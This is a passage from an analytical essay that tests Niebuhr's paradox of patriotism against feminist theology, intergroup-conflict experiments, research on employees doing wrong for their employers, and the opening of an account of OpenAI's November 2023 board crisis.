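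Koestler overstated his case about history. Merchants needed no sacred cause to run the Atlantic slave trade for profit, and nearly two million Africans died on its ships. Wars have often offered soldiers land or plunder as well as glory. Koestler also blamed fanaticism on poor coordination between ancient and recent parts of the human brain, which he hoped a drug might correct, but neuroscientists have largely abandoned the layered model of the brain he relied on. His observation about devotion could still be right. Suicide attackers, for example, give up any chance to enjoy their group's later success, so vicarious prestige alone cannot easily explain what they do, although some may look forward to fame or to a reward after death.

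### When there is too little self

All these writers assumed that the usual human fault is too much self, and that giving oneself up is a virtue or looks like one. Niebuhr set a standard that few people come near. Religion Online's *Love and Justice* describes the sacrificial love Christ showed on the cross as the highest ideal in his ethics. Niebuhr told Granfield that he used to call a purely liberal Protestant ethic relevant for "martyrs, mothers, and saints", but not for collective relationships.

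In 1960 Valerie Saiving, a theology student and mother, published an essay questioning whether self-sacrifice was the right ideal for women. She argued that theologians such as Niebuhr had mistaken men's experience for everyone's. Boys, she thought, have to prove themselves by achieving something, which makes them anxious and ambitious, so pride is a natural temptation for them. She summed up women's characteristic temptation as "underdevelopment or negation of the self". A woman who attends to everybody else's needs all day may never form purposes or opinions of her own. A preacher who tells her to be less proud and give more makes her problem worse.

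Judith Plaskow developed the criticism in *Sex, Sin and Grace* (1980), a study of Niebuhr and his fellow theologian Paul Tillich. She drew on Doris Lessing's novels to describe women who drift into roles others have prepared for them, and argued that this too is a failure of responsibility. She put more weight than Saiving had on what society expects of women and less on their biology.

Niebuhr's defenders can point out that he recognised a second form of sin besides pride. In sensuality, as he called it, a person flees from freedom by getting lost in some activity or pleasure. Plaskow knew this, but thought that he had made sensuality secondary to pride and had not properly understood self-loss. Saiving's claim about women in general is also too broad, since many men lose themselves in other people's purposes, as a soldier does when he obeys whatever his officer says.

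That soldier makes the feminist criticism relevant to patriotism. In Niebuhr's paradox, "unselfishness" covers a volunteer who has thought about the war, knows what he may lose, and goes anyway. It also seems to cover someone who goes because he has never had a will of his own, and both get equal praise. Saiving and Plaskow give a reason to withhold that praise from the second man, who may lose just as much but has hardly decided to give anything up.

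Self-loss is also a different explanation of why devoted citizens stop criticising their country. Niebuhr attributed it to fervour, which suggests that judgement returns when the excitement dies down. A person who has never formed independent judgement has none to recover, and might go along with a selfish policy quite calmly. A proud patriot needs to think less highly of his nation and of himself as part of it, while one who has lost himself needs more confidence in his own opinions, and urging him to be humbler would probably make him easier to use.

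### What mixed motives leave of the paradox

If a patriot's motives are always mixed, Niebuhr can't say that the nation turns something purely good into something bad, because some of the nation's selfishness came from its citizens' own selfishness. This makes his paradox harder to separate from the simpler idea that nations are greedy because their citizens are, since both can be true of the same person. Mixed motives also weaken the thought experiment in which citizens who used to give a tenth of their income and now give half must have become less selfish, because some of the increase might come from growing pride.

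The paradox still holds when pride makes up for only part of what the member gives up. The villager who got 2.5 units of pride for 5 units of work still gave up more than he gained, and he would have stayed at home if he hadn't cared about his neighbours. That is enough for Niebuhr's causal claim, because the dam depends partly on unselfishness even if it also depends on vanity. Likewise, OpenAI's employees could have acted from loyalty in 2023 even if they had other motives, as long as loyalty made a difference.

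Vicarious pride doesn't always harm outsiders. In the nineteenth century many Britons were proud of the Royal Navy's patrols against the slave trade, which British taxpayers paid for and on which sailors died. Pride can restrain a group if its members are proud of treating others fairly. Niebuhr would have replied, with some justification, that the same Britons often took the patrols as proof that they were fit to rule other people.

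To find out how much of a member's devotion is unselfish, one would have to remove the personal rewards. Someone who gives only when others are watching, or only while the group is winning, may be seeking prestige. Giving that continues in secret, or after the group has lost, is better evidence of concern for its members, though the giver could still be acting partly to feel virtuous.

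## Do experiments show people sacrificing for their group at outsiders' expense?

Laboratory games remove most of the rewards that make a patriot's motives hard to judge. The players usually don't know one another, decide in private, and receive no praise afterwards, so a player who gives up money for his team probably isn't seeking prestige. The experimenter can also control exactly how the gift affects everyone else. Psychologists and economists have used such games to study parochial altruism, which Weisel, in *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, defines as willingness to bear a personal cost to favour one's own group over another.

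### The intergroup prisoner's dilemma

The Israeli psychologist Gary Bornstein designed the game that fits Niebuhr's paradox most closely. In a common version, two teams of three compete, and each player decides how many of his ten tokens to keep and how many to give to his team. A token is worth 2 units to a player who keeps it. If he gives it to his team, he and his two teammates get 1 unit each, and each of the three opponents loses 1.

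A token is worth 2 units to a player who keeps it and 3 units to his team if he gives it, so each player does best by keeping his tokens, while his team does best if its members give everything. The six players together also do best if everyone keeps everything and goes home with 20 units. If all six are devoted enough to give everything to their teams, each gains 30 units from his own side, loses 30 to the other, and ends up with nothing. This is like the village with the dam, except that the people downstream can build one too.

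Weisel and Böhm (2015) point out in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* that people give quite a lot in this game. Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef (1994) compared it with a game that had the same individual incentives but no second team. People were more willing to give when a second team would lose as a result. This fits Niebuhr's claim that members' sacrifices supply a group's power, and his remark that the nation becomes real to its citizens when it is in conflict with another.

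When giving helps one side and hurts the other, we can't tell what the givers wanted. A player who loves his team and one who hates the opponents would make the same choice.

### Can people help their group without hurting others?

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-group love” and “out-group hate” as motives for individual participation in intergroup conflict*, separated the two motives by giving players a second way to help their team. With the same units as before, a token has these effects:

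| What the player does with a token | Himself | Each teammate | Each opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives it to the harmless pool | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Gives it to the harmful pool | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Both pools help the team equally, so the only reason to prefer the harmful one is a wish to see the opponents lose or to finish further ahead of them. Players who cared about their team and were indifferent to the opponents would have no reason to favor either pool, so they would put about half their gifts in each.

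The players put very little in the harmful pool. When Halevy and colleagues let teammates talk first, they gave more to the harmless pool but no more to the harmful one. Teams that played over many rounds also fought much less when the harmless pool was available. These results count against the idea, close to Bergson's view of the closed society, that devotion to a group requires hostility towards others.

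These results are much less damaging to Niebuhr, because the patriot he describes doesn't need to hate anybody. Sparing the opponents cost the players and their teams nothing, so the experiment can't show how much players would have paid to avoid harming them. A citizen also doesn't get to choose the pool. He pays his taxes or joins the army, and the government decides how to use his money or service. He is like a player in Bornstein's original game, or someone who hands his tokens to a captain.

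Teams of strangers have no grudges against each other, so Weisel and Böhm ran the game with football fans and supporters of political parties. These players were also generally reluctant to harm the other side, except when they objected to that side on moral grounds. Weisel and Böhm then tried a version in which a player could help only his own side or, at no extra cost to himself, help both sides. In this version, players left the other side out more often when relations between the groups were worse.

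This seems nearer to how most people treat foreigners. Few citizens want to ruin another country, but many won't do anything to help it, and a government with such citizens can do a good deal of damage. The available choices matter too. Weisel found that players given an opportunity to help the other group became less inclined to harm it.

An experiment in the collection *Parochial Altruism* (edited by Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann) bears on whether nations draw their strength from citizens' virtues or their vices. Carsten De Dreu, Daniel Berno Dussel and Femke Ten Velden found that self-sacrifice in a conflict between groups was stronger among pro-social people, who tend to share when they divide money with a stranger. If a group's power came only from its members' greed, the greedy players should have contributed the most. They also found parochial altruism especially among people whose minds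 were busy with another task. Perhaps we forget outsiders first when we have no attention to spare. That would fit Niebuhr's worry about fervour, though being busy is not the same as being fervent.

### Compatriots, foreigners and humanity

Most experiments on group favouritism use simpler games, in which a player can cooperate with one other person from either his own group or another. Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation*, combined 212 results from such games. People cooperated more with their own group, but the average difference was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. At that size, the average person dealing with an insider would be more cooperative than about 63% of people dealing with an outsider. Balliet and his co-authors also concluded that the difference came more from favouring insiders than from penalising outsiders.

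Some of this favouritism may not be altruistic. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, by Everett, Faber and Crockett, separates what a player wants for other people from what he expects them to do. In many games he may help his own group because he expects its members to help him back. The cleanest test is the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept whatever he gets, so the first player can expect nothing in return. Favouritism was weaker in dictator games than in games where the players depended on one another, which suggests that some of it comes from expecting help back.

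Angelo Romano and colleagues (2021) tested favouritism towards compatriots in *National Parochialism Is Ubiquitous Across 42 Nations Around the World*. More than 18,000 people decided whether to cooperate with someone from their own country, someone from another country, or someone whose nationality they didn't know. They cooperated more with compatriots, and to a similar degree across the 42 countries. It made no difference whether they decided in private or in public, which suggests that they weren't just trying to look good. This is good evidence for a modest form of Niebuhr's claim that the nation attracts altruism, since a typical player knew nothing about his partner except his country.

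In these games the outsider only misses out on some help. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people spent money to make outsiders worse off. They could pay to punish someone who had been stingy to a third person, and every unit they paid cost the offender three. When the victim was from their own language group, they punished stingy outsiders more severely than stingy members of their own group. They were partly enforcing a rule of fairness, but they evidently applied it more strictly to outsiders.

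The evidence gives less support to Niebuhr's claim that humanity is too vague to inspire devotion. Nancy Buchan and colleagues (2009) gave people in Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States money that they could keep, share with people from their own area, or put into a pool that also benefited people in other countries. People who had more contact with the wider world gave more to the worldwide pool relative to the local one, and so did people in more globalised countries. Contact may not be the cause, since open-minded people probably seek out more of it. But if humanity were simply too vague an idea, people's concern for it should not vary so much with how they live.

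### Does loyalty make people dishonest?

The games above test whether people will sacrifice for their group. Niebuhr's argument also requires that devotion loosen a group's moral restraints. Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman (2016), in *Blind loyalty?*, looked for a similar effect in nine studies of cheating.

In the basic experiment, students in groups of three either discussed loyalty for ten minutes and signed a pledge of loyalty to their group, or discussed globalisation and signed nothing. Each student then had five minutes alone to solve number puzzles, and each solution earned 25 cents for every member of the group. The students reported their own scores and put their answer sheets in a recycling bin. They had no reason to think anyone would check the sheets, but numbers on them allowed the experimenters to do so.

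The loyal students were more honest. In the first experiment, 20 per cent of them overstated their scores, against 44 per cent of the others. Hildreth and colleagues ran four such laboratory experiments. If we add up the results, 30 of the 165 students in the loyalty groups cheated (18 per cent), compared with 56 of the 123 others (46 per cent).

They explained this by saying that loyalty is a virtue, and that thinking about one virtue brings others to mind. In one experiment, they asked students to complete word fragments before doing the puzzles. Two-thirds of those who had pledged loyalty came up with at least one ethical word, such as "honest" or "moral", compared with a fifth of the others. None of the students who came up with such a word went on to cheat.

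Discussing loyalty for ten minutes is very different from Niebuhr's patriotism, so Hildreth and colleagues also studied college fraternities. Members solved puzzles for money that went to their fraternity, which meant that a member who cheated did it for his group and gained nothing directly. Again, the more loyal members tended to cheat less, although the relationship was weak enough that it might have been due to chance.

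Members who scored higher on loyalty were also more likely to say that they would report an incident of hazing, the abuse of new members. This is only weak evidence against Niebuhr's claim that devotion dulls criticism, because loyalty accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in their answers and the incident was hypothetical. The questionnaire also measured loyalty partly by whether members expected one another to confront unethical behaviour, so it is not surprising that high scorers said they would speak up.

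Hildreth and colleagues then added competition. In a second fraternity study, all members could win the same bonus for their house, but the house president sent them different messages. Some read only a request to take the tasks seriously and a wish of good luck. Others also read that the house was competing with two others for a big bonus, that the competition was tough, and that he knew they could win. An online experiment used similar messages, with a pledge of loyalty to a group of strangers. These are the percentages who cheated in each study:

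| Group and message | More loyal | Less loyal |
|---|---|---|
| Fraternities, plain message | 23 | 55 |
| Fraternities, message about competition | 66 | 42 |
| Online, plain message | 31 | 65 |
| Online, message about competition | 51 | 60 |

Hildreth and colleagues concluded that loyal people cheated more when competition was high. I think the figures in the table support a narrower conclusion. In the fraternities that read about competition, loyal members cheated more often than the others, but a gap that size would turn up by chance about one time in twelve. Online, loyal participants still cheated slightly less than the others.

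Competition clearly made the loyal less honest than they had been without it. In the fraternities, cheating among the most loyal members almost tripled, while among the rest it didn't reliably change. So loyalty worked against cheating until the leader told members that winning mattered, and then the loyal responded to him. Lloyd George's appeal to national honour at the Mansion House depended on the same sort of listener. If this holds up, a person who is the most scrupulous member of a group on an ordinary day can be among the least scrupulous during a contest, and Niebuhr was right to put the danger in crises.

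There are two reasons for caution. The samples were small, with between 22 and 55 people behind each percentage in the table, and the second author is Francesca Gino. In June 2023 Harvard placed her on leave and asked for the retraction of four articles she had co-authored, because of concerns about data tampering. She has denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Her two co-authors on the loyalty article said she had not collected the data for any of its nine studies. They said this to Many Co-Authors, a website that some of her collaborators set up to record where the data in her articles came from. The site's organisers post such answers without checking them. The co-authors' statement is reassuring, but an independent team repeating the fraternity study would be more so.

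### The oxytocin experiments

In *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Regulates Parochial Altruism in Intergroup Conflict Among Humans*, De Dreu and colleagues (2010) looked for a biological basis for favouring one's own group. They gave men either oxytocin, a hormone made in the brain, or a placebo, and neither the men nor the experimenters knew which. The men played games for money with their own group and a rival one. In three experiments, oxytocin increased trust and cooperation within the group. It also made the men more aggressive towards rivals in defence, but not in attack.

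A follow-up study, *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members* (De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues, 2012), included men who had little to lose themselves if the rival group refused to cooperate, but whose teammates had a lot to lose. In that situation, men who had taken oxytocin became less cooperative towards the rivals, while men who had taken a placebo did not. The men on oxytocin seem to have been protecting their teammates, like a soldier who fights for his comrades even when he is in no danger himself.

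The distinction between defence and attack has since become less clear. *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans* reported that the hormone also helped groups coordinate when they were trying to exploit a rival. The better-known claim that oxytocin makes people more trusting has replicated poorly. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues could not reproduce an earlier result of this kind, which some of them had helped to produce. Those replications don't cover the games between groups, but they gave people the hormone in the same way, so I would give the 2010 findings little weight. Niebuhr's argument would stand even if those findings were wrong, because it doesn't depend on what causes people to favour their own group.

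### Could self-sacrifice and hostility have evolved together?

Parochial altruism is hard to explain by evolution. People who risk their lives for their group should leave fewer descendants than people who stay at home, and people hostile to other groups miss out on trade and help. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles, the economists who described the Papua New Guinea experiment, used a computer simulation to study how both traits could have survived.

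One simulation had 20 groups of 26 adults, with numbers meant to resemble hunter-gatherer life. Each person was either an altruist or not, and either hostile to outsiders or tolerant of them. An altruist gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 for the group, shared by all 26 members, so he got back less than a tenth of what he gave up. Tolerant people gained from dealing with tolerant people in other groups, as long as the two groups were at peace. Peace became less likely as the number of hostile members in the two groups rose.

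Only people who were both hostile and altruistic fought, because tolerant people had no quarrel and hostile egoists would not risk their lives for others. Wars broke out mainly when one side had many more fighters than the other, since evenly matched groups tend to avoid fighting. Each war killed 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides. The losing side suffered further deaths, with more of them in more lopsided wars, and the winners' children took the places of the dead.

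The simulated population was usually in one of two states. In the peaceful state, most people were tolerant egoists, only 4 per cent were hostile altruists, and about a quarter of the dealings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds of the people were hostile altruists, and three-quarters of the dealings between groups were hostile. A population could stay in either state for a very long time and then switch in less than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

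Neither altruism nor hostility could survive without the other. When altruists had no wars to win, egoists in their own group exploited them, and hostile people who weren't altruistic only missed out on trade. People with both traits won wars for their group, but they made a sacrifice to do so. In most conditions, a fighter would have left more descendants by being tolerant or selfish, even allowing for the greater risk that his group would lose.

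A simulation like this can show that an explanation is internally consistent, but not that things happened that way. Choi and Bowles acknowledge that they had no evidence that genes for such behaviour exist, and that they showed only that a warlike disposition, if it exists, could have evolved together with altruism and war. They also warn that the model would have to include learning before anyone could apply it to people today, since teaching and upbringing can redirect or even override hostility to outsiders.

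The simulation also does not undermine Halevy and colleagues' finding that people help their team without wanting to harm its rivals. Choi and Bowles assumed that only hostile altruists would fight, so the simulation could not have shown that friendly ones would. Niebuhr might have questioned that assumption, since a soldier can serve in an unjust war because his country asked him to, without disliking the enemy.

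### What games among strangers leave out

Players in these games can usually read in the instructions exactly what each choice will do to the other side, but the citizen Niebuhr describes has no such information. In the summer of 1911, for example, the British public didn't know that Germany had no designs on Moroccan territory. Much of the harm that loyal people do may depend on that kind of ignorance, which the games remove by stating the payoffs. The games also provide almost no test of Niebuhr's claim that devotion destroys criticism, because a player can refuse to give but has no policy to object to and no comrades to call him a traitor for objecting.

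Most of the teams also last about an hour. Players who have just met and will probably never meet again can favour one another, but they can hardly be loyal in the sense of a lasting attachment. The fraternity members and football fans come closer because their attachment was real, but they risked only small sums, whereas a patriot may risk his life and an employee his career.

It's hard to tell which way all this distorts the results. People with years of shared history would probably give up more for their group than strangers do, and they might more easily excuse the harm to outsiders. But they also have reputations to protect and friends outside the group, and the outsiders they harm can complain, sue or hit back, none of which happens to a player who puts tokens in the harmful pool.

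## Do loyal employees do wrong for their employers?

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers designing a diesel car for the American market realised that they could not meet emissions limits and still make a car that enough people would buy. They wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. When American regulators made this public in 2015, hundreds of thousands of the cars were on the road, some emitting up to forty times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Two years later, a court in Detroit sentenced one of the engineers, James Liang, to forty months in prison. His lawyer said that Liang had acted out of misguided loyalty to his employer.

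A defence lawyer has good reason to say so, and Liang also had a job to keep. But if the lawyer was right, Liang did for a company roughly what Niebuhr's patriots do for a nation. Management researchers have studied this kind of wrongdoing since about 2010, mostly with questionnaires. *Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior Across the Cultures* (Mishra, Sharma and Verma, 2024) drew on 91 published articles with 36,664 participants.

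### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers call such wrongdoing unethical pro-organizational behavior. The usual definition, quoted by Gigol (2021) in *Leadership, religiousness, state ownership of an enterprise and unethical pro-organizational behavior*, covers acts meant to help an organization or its members that break a society's core values, laws or standards of proper conduct. In the standard questionnaire, employees rate how far they agree that, to help their company, they would, for example, exaggerate the quality of its products to customers, hide damaging information from the public, or hold back a refund from a customer it had overcharged by accident.

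Santalla de Banderali, Malavé and colleagues (2025), in *Unethical pro-organizational behavior in Hispanic American contexts*, add that the act must be deliberate and neither part of the job description nor explicitly requested by a manager. Liang's work would therefore not count if his superiors told him to do it. This strict definition covers only wrongdoing that employees volunteer, so it leaves out obedience, which must account for a good deal of what companies do wrong.

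Organizational identification is how much people feel that they and their employer are one. Most researchers measure it with a scale by the organizational psychologists Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth. The scale has six statements, including that criticism of the organization feels like a personal insult, that its successes are one's own, and that one usually says "we" when talking about it.

None of the six statements mentions giving anything up. A high scorer might be ready to make sacrifices for his colleagues, or might just enjoy working somewhere famous, which is closer to what Niebuhr called vicarious selfishness. Identification is therefore only a rough stand-in for loyalty. Gigol also separates identification from commitment, which can rest on affection, a sense of duty to stay, or what the person would lose by leaving. A man who stays for his pension is committed in that last sense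 but may not identify with the company at all.

### Returning a favour

Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell expected that identifying with an employer would be enough by itself to lead employees to do wrong for it. BYU, Bingham's university, illustrated their reasoning in *Why employees do bad things for companies they love* with a community activist who works for a manufacturer that prides itself on its social programmes. They thought she might cut corners to help a company whose values she shared.

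They then surveyed several hundred workers and found, to their surprise, that believing in the company did not seem to be enough to make people do wrong for it. *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) reports two field studies in which employees who identified strongly with their organization were more likely to do wrong for it if they also believed strongly in reciprocity, the principle that one should return a favour. So the activist becomes a risk if she feels the company has treated her well and that she owes it something.

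There are two ways to understand this result. Suppose a company keeps paying an employee through a long illness, and he later hides a fault in one of its products. He may be repaying a debt, or he may be hoping for a promotion because he has learned that the company looks after people who look after it. Umphress and colleagues suggested that the employees might expect a future reward. Speaking to his university, Bingham talked more about conscientious people who want what is best for the company. Someone who believes that favours should be returned could have either motive, so we can't tell from the result which is more common.

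Neither hope of promotion nor a sense of debt is quite the motive Niebuhr described. The first isn't unselfish. The second may be, but an employee who is repaying a debt could reasonably decide at some point that he has done enough. Niebuhr's patriot also feels grateful to his country, even for its hills and rivers, but he doesn't calculate how much he owes it.

### How strong is the link?

Later researchers often found a link between identification and wrongdoing without taking reciprocity into account. Santalla de Banderali and colleagues list more than a dozen studies that found this link and two that did not. In *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023) pooled 31 samples with 8,861 people and found an average correlation of 0.19, after correcting for the unreliability of the questionnaires. A correlation of 0 means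 no connection and 1 a perfect one.

A correlation of 0.19 is small. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about 56 per cent of the more attached half of employees will be in the half more willing to do wrong for the company, compared with 44 per cent of the less attached half. Choosing devoted employees would therefore be only slightly better than choosing at random as a way to find people willing to do wrong.

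The link was somewhat stronger among men, but it did not depend on how long people had worked for the organization. If loyalty grows slowly and then takes over a person's judgement, one would expect the link to be stronger among long-serving employees.

Luan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, combined 67 samples with nearly 21,000 people. They too found more wrongdoing among employees who identified with their organization, and also among those who were satisfied with their jobs or whose managers inspired them to work for a larger purpose. Companies try hard to bring these things about. People who saw being moral as central to who they were reported less wrongdoing.

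Gigol's survey of 389 Polish employees is even closer to Niebuhr's idea that the trouble starts with something good. Employees with sincere, self-aware managers identified more with their employers, as did religious employees and employees of state-owned companies. The more people identified with their employers, the more willing they were to do wrong for them. But at the same level of identification, employees of state-owned companies reported less wrongdoing, so something about these companies, or the people who choose to work there, apparently made wrongdoing less likely.

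### Is it devotion or self-interest?

Steele, Rees and Berry (2024), in *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, tested the assumption that people engage in this behavior mainly to help their employers. They sorted the characteristics and attitudes that researchers had compared with this kind of wrongdoing into two sets, one mostly about concern for others and one mostly about self-interest. The average correlation with this wrongdoing was 0.09 for concern for others and 0.33 for self-interest. The results matched two of the eight predictions that should hold if employees cheat for the company's sake, and seven of the eight that should hold if they cheat for their own.

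This makes it harder to apply the paradox of patriotism to companies, because it suggests that the employees who lie for their firm are mostly self-interested. Steele and colleagues didn't rule out devotion, and they proposed a new definition of the behaviour that allows for both motives.

Some of the gap between 0.09 and 0.33 may come from differences in candour. People often score high on a self-interest questionnaire by admitting something unflattering, such as that they manipulate others. People who will admit to that will probably also admit that they would mislead a customer, while people who want to look good will deny both. The two sets of answers would then be correlated even if selfish people were no more likely to cheat for their employers. Questions about concern for others let people look good, so they would produce no such effect, or the opposite one.

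Neither of two related meta-analyses from 2026 concerns the effect of loyalty. In *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors' work attitudes, behaviors, and performance*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined 55 studies with 18,074 people to examine what goes along with doing wrong for the organization. Employees who did so were somewhat more likely to help out beyond their duties (a correlation of 0.23), but also to feel burnt out or want to leave (0.24), and to break rules in ways that hurt the organization itself (0.23). Their performance was not reliably better or worse.

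Someone who covers up for his company but also cheats on his expenses hardly seems selflessly devoted to it. But Li and colleagues counted deceiving customers as rule-breaking that hurts the organization, though it is also a standard example of wrongdoing on the organization's behalf. Part of the correlation between the two kinds of wrongdoing may come from measuring the same behavior twice.

Harun and Mohd Taib (2026), in *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees' Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour*, combined 12 studies with 6,892 people and found that employees with bullying, exploitative, domineering or dishonest managers were moderately more likely to do wrong for the organization. Some may have been copying their managers and others may have been afraid of them, and neither motive requires loyalty. At the American bank Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets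 opened huge numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for, and by 2016 the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over it. There is little reason to think those employees were unusually loyal to the bank.

### When the employer is the victim

Employees can also do wrong for a boss at the company's expense, for example by hiding the boss's mistakes from head office. *Re-examine the influence of organizational identification on unethical pro-supervisor behavior* (Sun, Shi and Wang, 2022) found that people who identified more strongly with their employer did less of this kind of wrong. The study surveyed 578 Chinese employees three times, two weeks apart, measuring identification in the first round and wrongdoing in the last. The correlation was −0.14, about as weak as the usual positive correlation between identification and wrongdoing for the company.

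Sun and colleagues adapted their statements from an earlier study, which asked employees whether they would deceive other people for their boss's sake. In that study, employees who identified more with their organization were more willing to do so. Sun and colleagues changed the victim from "others" to the organization, and this time employees who identified more with it were less willing to deceive for their boss. They explained that people who feel part of an organization feel obliged to look after it. This sense of obligation restrained employees less where managers favoured their friends, perhaps because employees there could more easily believe that the organization really wanted loyalty to the boss.

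This study fits Niebuhr's view rather well, although it seems at first to contradict the others. He thought the nation restrains its citizens' selfishness towards one another and gives it an outlet abroad. An employee who would deceive customers but never his company behaves in the same way. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies involved different people. Giving the same employees both sets of statements, so that only who got hurt changed, would be a better test and easy to do.

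### Reporting what others have done

An employee who never lies for the company can still help it do wrong by keeping quiet. The psychologists Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young (2013) studied whistleblowing, or reporting someone's wrongdoing to a third party, as a choice between fairness and loyalty. People who valued fairness more than loyalty said they would be more willing to report others. To test whether these values affected the decision, the researchers encouraged some people to endorse fairness and others to endorse loyalty. Those encouraged to endorse fairness were more willing to report. The same thing happened in an online marketplace, where participants could actually report someone.

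They also asked people to recall real cases. People who had reported wrongdoing cited fairness as their reason, while those who had kept quiet cited loyalty. These accounts deserve some scepticism, because loyalty is a more comfortable explanation for keeping quiet than fear of losing one's job.

The experiments are useful because they can show cause and effect, which surveys of employees can't. But an employee has several loyalties. A warehouse worker who tells his manager that a colleague is stealing is disloyal to the colleague and loyal to the company. If he tells a regulator that the company is dumping chemicals in a river, he is disloyal to the company, and probably to his colleagues too, since they could lose their jobs. Waytz and his colleagues showed that thinking about loyalty in general makes people less willing to report wrongdoing, but not that attachment to an employer does.

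The more loyal fraternity members, by contrast, were more likely to say they would report hazing. But the questionnaire they answered treated confronting wrongdoing as part of loyalty, while Waytz and his co-authors set loyalty against fairness. How people act may depend on which idea of loyalty they have in mind.

Unlike Niebuhr's fervent citizen, the silent employee in these studies has kept his critical attitude. He knows that something is wrong and has decided that saying so would be worse. The result is the same for the customers or the neighbours, but the remedies are different. Telling him more about the harm won't help much. A promise that nobody will punish him, or a colleague who agrees to speak up with him, might help more.

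### What surveys cannot settle

Most of this evidence is self-reported, and many people would rather not admit to a researcher that they would lie for their company. Devoted employees may be especially reluctant, because the admission also makes their company look bad. If so, the true link is stronger than 0.19. Santalla de Banderali and colleagues surveyed 652 employees in Ecuador and Venezuela and analysed the answers both with and without a correction for people's wish to look good, which they say earlier researchers had not allowed for.

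It is also hard to know what causes what. Identification may lead to wrongdoing, but Li and colleagues cite researchers who argue that wrongdoing can also strengthen identification, because people feel proud of having helped. A salesman who has lied for his company may also need to believe that it deserved the lie. Or identification and wrongdoing may share a cause, such as a generous manager who inspires affection and sets high targets. Many researchers ask all their questions at once. Sun and colleagues spread theirs over a month, which stops a bad mood on one day from affecting every answer. But they measured identification only at the start and wrongdoing only at the end, so they could not see whether a change in one followed a change in the other.

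The samples come from a limited part of the world. Santalla de Banderali and colleagues report that China and the United States supply more of the research than any other country, and Harun and Mohd Taib's studies came from four Asian countries and the United States. The results may not hold elsewhere, because the consequences of losing a job and the treatment of people who complain vary widely between countries. Harun and Mohd Taib also found signs that researchers may have published positive results more readily than negative ones, but after a further check they saw no reason to adjust their estimate.

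### Paid to stay and free to leave

A company can use wages to get work from employees who feel no loyalty to it, much as the village with the dam could have used its constable. Volkswagen didn't need its engineers to be loyal to get them to write software that cheated on emissions tests.

Devoted employees can still do things for a company that it can't put in a contract. No sensible manager writes down that he wants customers misled, and he may not want to know about it either. If devoted employees mislead customers unasked, the company keeps the profit and can honestly deny having ordered it. This may be the most Niebuhrian thing about the behaviour, since the company can benefit from wrongdoing that no one at the top had to choose.

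In practice, it is hard to tell what employees do voluntarily. Irshad and Bashir (2020), in *The Dark Side of Organizational Identification*, surveyed 259 hospitality workers and found that identification led to wrongdoing through extra effort that employees felt the organization expected of them. The effect was stronger among those who got on well with their managers. These employees were both attached to their organization and under pressure from it, and their attachment may be why the pressure worked.

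A company can also do wrong more easily than the small average effects suggest, because it rarely needs every employee to take part. A few dozen people can conceal a fault that affects millions of customers. But one person with the documents can expose them, so the company needs everyone who finds out to keep quiet, whereas a nation at war can lose the support of a tenth of its citizens and carry on much as before.

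Most employees who object can also leave, whereas Niebuhr's citizens mostly could not. Their leaving limits what a company can do only if they are hard to replace. When a bank teller resigns over dishonest sales targets, the bank hires another, and those who stay can live with the targets. Over time the staff becomes more compliant, even though no one has become more devoted. The company has much more to fear from people who would take years to replace, especially if they are willing to leave together.

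## What did OpenAI's staff do in November 2023?

Many of the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave together in November 2023 would have been very hard to replace. They accused their board of damaging the company and its mission.

### Who controlled OpenAI?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is generally smarter than humans, would benefit all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured to raise money from investors but left the nonprofit's board in control. The directors' duty was to the mission, not to the investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had pledged as much as $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

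So the board could dismiss the chief executive even if every investor and employee wanted him to stay. Three of its six members ran the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders with no stake in the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

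### From Friday to Sunday

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving. The board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. It gave no examples. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned the same day. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), three more people then left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

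The directors had more evidence than they made public. At the request of the three outside directors, Sutskever had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which records his sworn testimony in 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, shows that he sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati, and he had accepted some of her second-hand stories without checking them with the people involved. The staff had to judge the dismissal without seeing this evidence, some of which was weak.

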